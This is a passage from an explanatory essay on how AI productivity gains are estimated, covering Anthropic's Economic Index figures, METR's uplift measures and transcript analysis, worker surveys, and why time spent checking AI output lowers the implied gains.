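share of work × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI) = 0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177

METR puts this at about 17%, which over ten years is roughly the 1.8% a year that Anthropic reported. The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard way of adding up savings across an economy. The logarithm comes from assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task as it gets faster. They then do more of it, but each extra piece is worth less.

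Anthropic says it can't account for time that people spend outside the conversation, "including validating the quality or accuracy of Claude's work". Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 20 in the chat. The implied gain falls quickly as checking outside the chat is added:

| Checking outside the chat | Total time with AI | Speed gain | Implied gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 5 times | 17.7% |
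| 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 4 times | 15.2% |
| 15 minutes | 35 minutes | 2.9 times | 11.5% |
| 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 2 times | 7.6% |
| 80 minutes | 100 minutes | None | 0% |

With 15 minutes of outside checking, the task is still much faster than by hand, but more than a third of the implied gain is gone. The result is the same if a colleague does the checking, provided the colleague's time is worth as much as the user's. But only extra checking should reduce the gain. If somebody would also have spent 15 minutes checking the version done by hand, the right comparison is 115 minutes with 35, and the implied gain is 13.1%.

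Anthropic's estimate includes some checking time. Anthropic told Claude to consider the time users spent reading replies, reviewing output and, if directly relevant, running code outside the conversation. But Claude had to guess these times from the text. When Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long software tasks take people, they were only slightly less accurate than developers' own forecasts. However, Anthropic had no real-world records of how long people spent working with Claude, so it couldn't test the estimates that include checking time.

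In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic acknowledged that gains would be smaller if workers had to check the output. It multiplied the saving on each task by the share of conversations in which Claude succeeded. This lowered its estimate of extra productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for conversations on Claude.ai and to 1.0 for use through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude.

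That correction accounts for failures but not for the work of checking, because a user doesn't know in advance which conversations succeeded and has to check those too. Claude also judged whether each conversation succeeded, so one with an error that neither it nor the user noticed could count as a success.

The adjustment also assumes that failed attempts take no time. If two attempts in three succeed, Anthropic's method cuts the 17.7% gain to 11.8%. But if the user spends 20 minutes on every attempt and does the failed third by hand, the average time is 53 minutes and the implied gain is 6.9%. Adding 15 minutes of checking to every attempt raises the average to 68 minutes and cuts the gain to 4.2%. These lower estimates are probably too pessimistic, since many users can repair a failed answer instead of starting again. Anthropic's method suits people who know which parts of a job AI works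 on and use it only for those.

Other choices affect the estimate even more than checking does. In the January report, Anthropic counted savings only for tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, because that cutoff reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8%. Including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 percentage points a year. Anthropic also considered jobs in which slow tasks hold up fast ones, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but spends just as long in class. Such bottlenecks, possibly including checking, could cut the gain by half or more, depending on how much tasks rely on one another.

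### Doing more of what AI makes cheap

People change what they work on when some of it gets faster, so METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster people could now do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would have taken without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth.

In METR's example, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still divides her day equally, so she writes four documents and eight pull requests. METR measures the value of her day as the square root of the product of these two numbers, which is highest when she divides her time equally.

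| Kind of uplift | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents, 4 pull requests) | 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with it | 33% |
| Value | √(4 × 8) ÷ √(4 × 4) | 41% |
| New tasks (4 documents, 8 pull requests) | 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with it | 50% |

An estimate based on her old tasks understates the gain in value because it ignores her chance to shift towards work that now takes less time. An estimate based on her new tasks overstates it because she wouldn't have spent twelve hours producing that mix without AI. The gap between the estimates widens as AI gets faster. If a pull request had taken five hours before AI and took one now, the estimates would be 67% for the old tasks and 200% for the new ones, and the gain in value would be 124%.

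All three measures count only the engineer's time. Suppose a colleague needs two more hours in total to review her eight AI-written pull requests than to review her old ones, or 15 minutes for each new one. The team then spends ten hours instead of eight, and the gain in value per hour falls from 41% to 13%.

METR ranks the three gains on the assumption that people know how much AI helps with each task, and notes that the ranking can fail if they don't.

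In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe an extreme case, "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One author started building personal apps once Claude Code could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app might have taken months without AI, so the time saved looks enormous. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill think such tasks partly explain why people report being two to ten times as productive while national growth remains modest.

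METR thinks Anthropic's estimate is probably too high for a similar reason. Anthropic applied the speed gain from observed conversations to a whole category of work, such as preparing letters and memos. If people bring Claude the memos it handles best, or write extra ones because memos are now easy to write, the rest of their writing may not be five times as fast.

How readily people can replace one kind of work with another also determines how much the omitted checking matters. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives this formula for the gain in output:

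new output ÷ old output = [(1 − s) + s × β^(ε − 1)]^(1 ÷ (ε − 1))

Here s is the share of time that people spent on the affected work before AI, β is how many times faster it becomes, and ε measures how readily people shift between the two kinds of work. If s is 10%, adding 15 minutes of checking to the 100-minute task has these effects:

| How readily people can shift between tasks | Gain at 5 times the speed | Gain at 2.9 times the speed |
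|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ε = 0) | 8.7% | 7.0% |
| Shares of time stay the same (ε close to 1) | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| Fairly readily (ε = 2) | 40.0% | 18.6% |

Leaving out the extra checking more than doubles the estimate if people can shift fairly readily. It makes little difference if they can't, because the rest of their work limits the gain.

### Estimates from agent transcripts

METR has tried to estimate uplift from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical employees produced in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in them. METR divided that estimate by the time people had spent with the agent and got time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the employee. It calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on the employees' real gains.

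METR measured time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute blocks and counting every block in which the employee typed a message. Suppose an employee sends a message at 10:02, reads and tests the agent's code, and sends the next message at 10:47. METR's method counts this as 20 minutes. If the work would have taken two hours by hand, the estimated speedup is a factor of 6, but it should be about 2.7 if she spent the full 45 minutes checking. The 20-minute count would be fair if she had worked on something else while the agent ran, but the transcript doesn't record which she did.

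The method handles some failures correctly. If an agent's work fails and the user says so, the method counts the time she spent on it but not the failed output. But the judge tended to count work as successful when a user left without saying whether it had worked, and it missed cases in which a later session undid or retried earlier work. In the 34 cases METR used to test it, the judge also usually gave longer times for unaided work than people did.

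People had also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the time the pull requests were estimated to take without the agent. Employees don't spend the whole day working with an agent, either. In METR's example, someone who is four times as fast for half the day and no faster in meetings for the other half is only 2.5 times as fast overall.

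When METR asked several of these employees how much faster they had been, they all gave lower figures than the estimates from their transcripts. That is unusual, since the developers in METR's first trial greatly overestimated their gains. Transcript estimates could therefore be less accurate than people's own impressions, at least for employees who know how unreliable those impressions can be.

### What workers report

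From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expected this difference if people were using AI for extra work of lower value.

METR gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Two of the value questions should have produced similar answers but didn't. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about earlier overestimates. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their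 gains.

Like the programmer at the online shop, a respondent may also not know how much checking she has caused. METR recommends that AI companies survey managers because it thinks they may give less biased answers. Managers may also be better placed to notice how much work one employee's speed creates for another.

Surveys can pick up benefits that timing misses. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users, of whom 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in the scope of their work and 69% in its quality. The respondents were fairly active users, and Anthropic didn't check their work, so the percentages don't measure how much it improved.

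Researchers also measure productivity in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical paper used about five. Even when two studies both measure task time, one may use a clock while the other asks developers how they felt.

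In the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, 71.1% of results based on people's perceptions were positive, compared with 54.5% of objective results. Some survey questions make positive results more likely. A developer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" could mean either that it stayed the same or that it fell.

Wittig and colleagues counted several results from some papers as independent, so they treat the comparison as exploratory. They found that developers often reported gains while criticizing the tools' accuracy. They recommend that studies measure both speed and the later effort that imperfect suggestions cause.

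### Errors in both directions

Leaving out checking makes AI look more useful than it is, but other omissions make it look less useful. Developers in METR's second experiment kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study. A timed comparison may also treat a thoroughly tested program and an untested one as equal. And if AI lets someone do a job she couldn't do before, there is no earlier completion time for comparison.

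Suppose a study estimates that AI saves a team 40 hours a month, but the estimate leaves out 15 extra hours of review and 5 hours of later repairs. The real saving on those tasks is 20 hours, half the estimate. But the team also kept one large project out of the study because nobody wanted to do it by hand, and AI cut that project from 60 hours to 20. With that project included, the total saving is 60 hours, so the study's estimate was too low even though it left out review and repairs.

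### When total output already includes checking

A company can sometimes avoid these problems by comparing its total output with the total hours its employees work. Suppose ten people work a combined 400 hours a week and produce 100 reports for clients. Each report takes three hours to write and one to review, and everyone can do both jobs. AI halves the writing time, but review now takes 1.75 hours. Each report now needs 3.25 hours, so the company can produce 123 a week.

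A study that measured only writing would find that people work twice as fast, but the company's output rises by only 23% because the extra review uses up much of the time saved. If review still took an hour, the same people could produce 160 reports. The 23% therefore already reflects the extra checking, even if no timesheet records it separately.

This measurement works only if the company counts reports that clients accept and includes everyone's hours. If employees did another 40 hours of checking at home without recording it, the company could produce 135 reports and would seem to have gained 35%. The measurement also has to run long enough to include the time spent repairing mistakes found later. If a client spends an evening correcting a report, that time doesn't appear in the company's figures.

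### Hours, pay and national output

Official labor productivity is an economy's output divided by the hours people work. Those hours include a reviewer's paid time, even if nobody knows that AI caused the extra work. But the measure can't show how much of a change in productivity AI caused, because investment, the business cycle and many other factors also affect it.

Time savings may also not show up in the statistics. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or 1.4% when averaged over all workers. About half of the users saved little or no time. The 3.8% is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures by occupation, where the largest average saving is about 2.8%.

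Suh and Oh also asked how much each person's output had changed. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. They conclude that workers mostly took the gain as free time on the job. Someone who saves an hour and a half in a 40-hour week and uses it for longer breaks is better off. But if the statistics still record 40 hours and the same output, measured productivity doesn't change.

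That explanation is plausible, but the correlation isn't strong evidence for it. People can't easily estimate either number, and random errors in their answers would pull the correlation towards zero. The survey also couldn't show whether one worker's saving had created more checking for another. Less experienced workers reported larger savings, perhaps partly because they found fewer of the mistakes.

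*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites research by Humlum and Vestergaard in which Danish workers seem to have mostly spent the time they saved with AI on other work, not leisure. About 8% of chatbot users had new tasks because of AI, rising to 17% where employers actively promoted it. Checking AI output could be one of these tasks, but these figures don't show how many workers took it on.

The same Danish researchers compared surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces with employment records. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they found little immediate effect on earnings or employment. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, so they cover much weaker tools than today's. Pay is also an indirect measure of productivity, because an employer may keep the gain, and a worker who now checks AI output all day may earn the same as before.

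National output can rise because of a mistake. If a customer follows bad advice from a chatbot and pays a plumber $200 to repair the damage, the $200 counts as output. Her own work wouldn't count if she spent Saturday repairing it herself.

Productivity estimates also mostly leave out AI's benefits at home. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used internet browsing records and found that after households adopted ChatGPT, they spent a smaller share of their browsing time on productive tasks and a larger share on leisure. ChatGPT may have helped them finish those tasks sooner, but some of the drop could also come from people no longer opening other websites to check what they read. Browsing records alone can't distinguish between these explanations.
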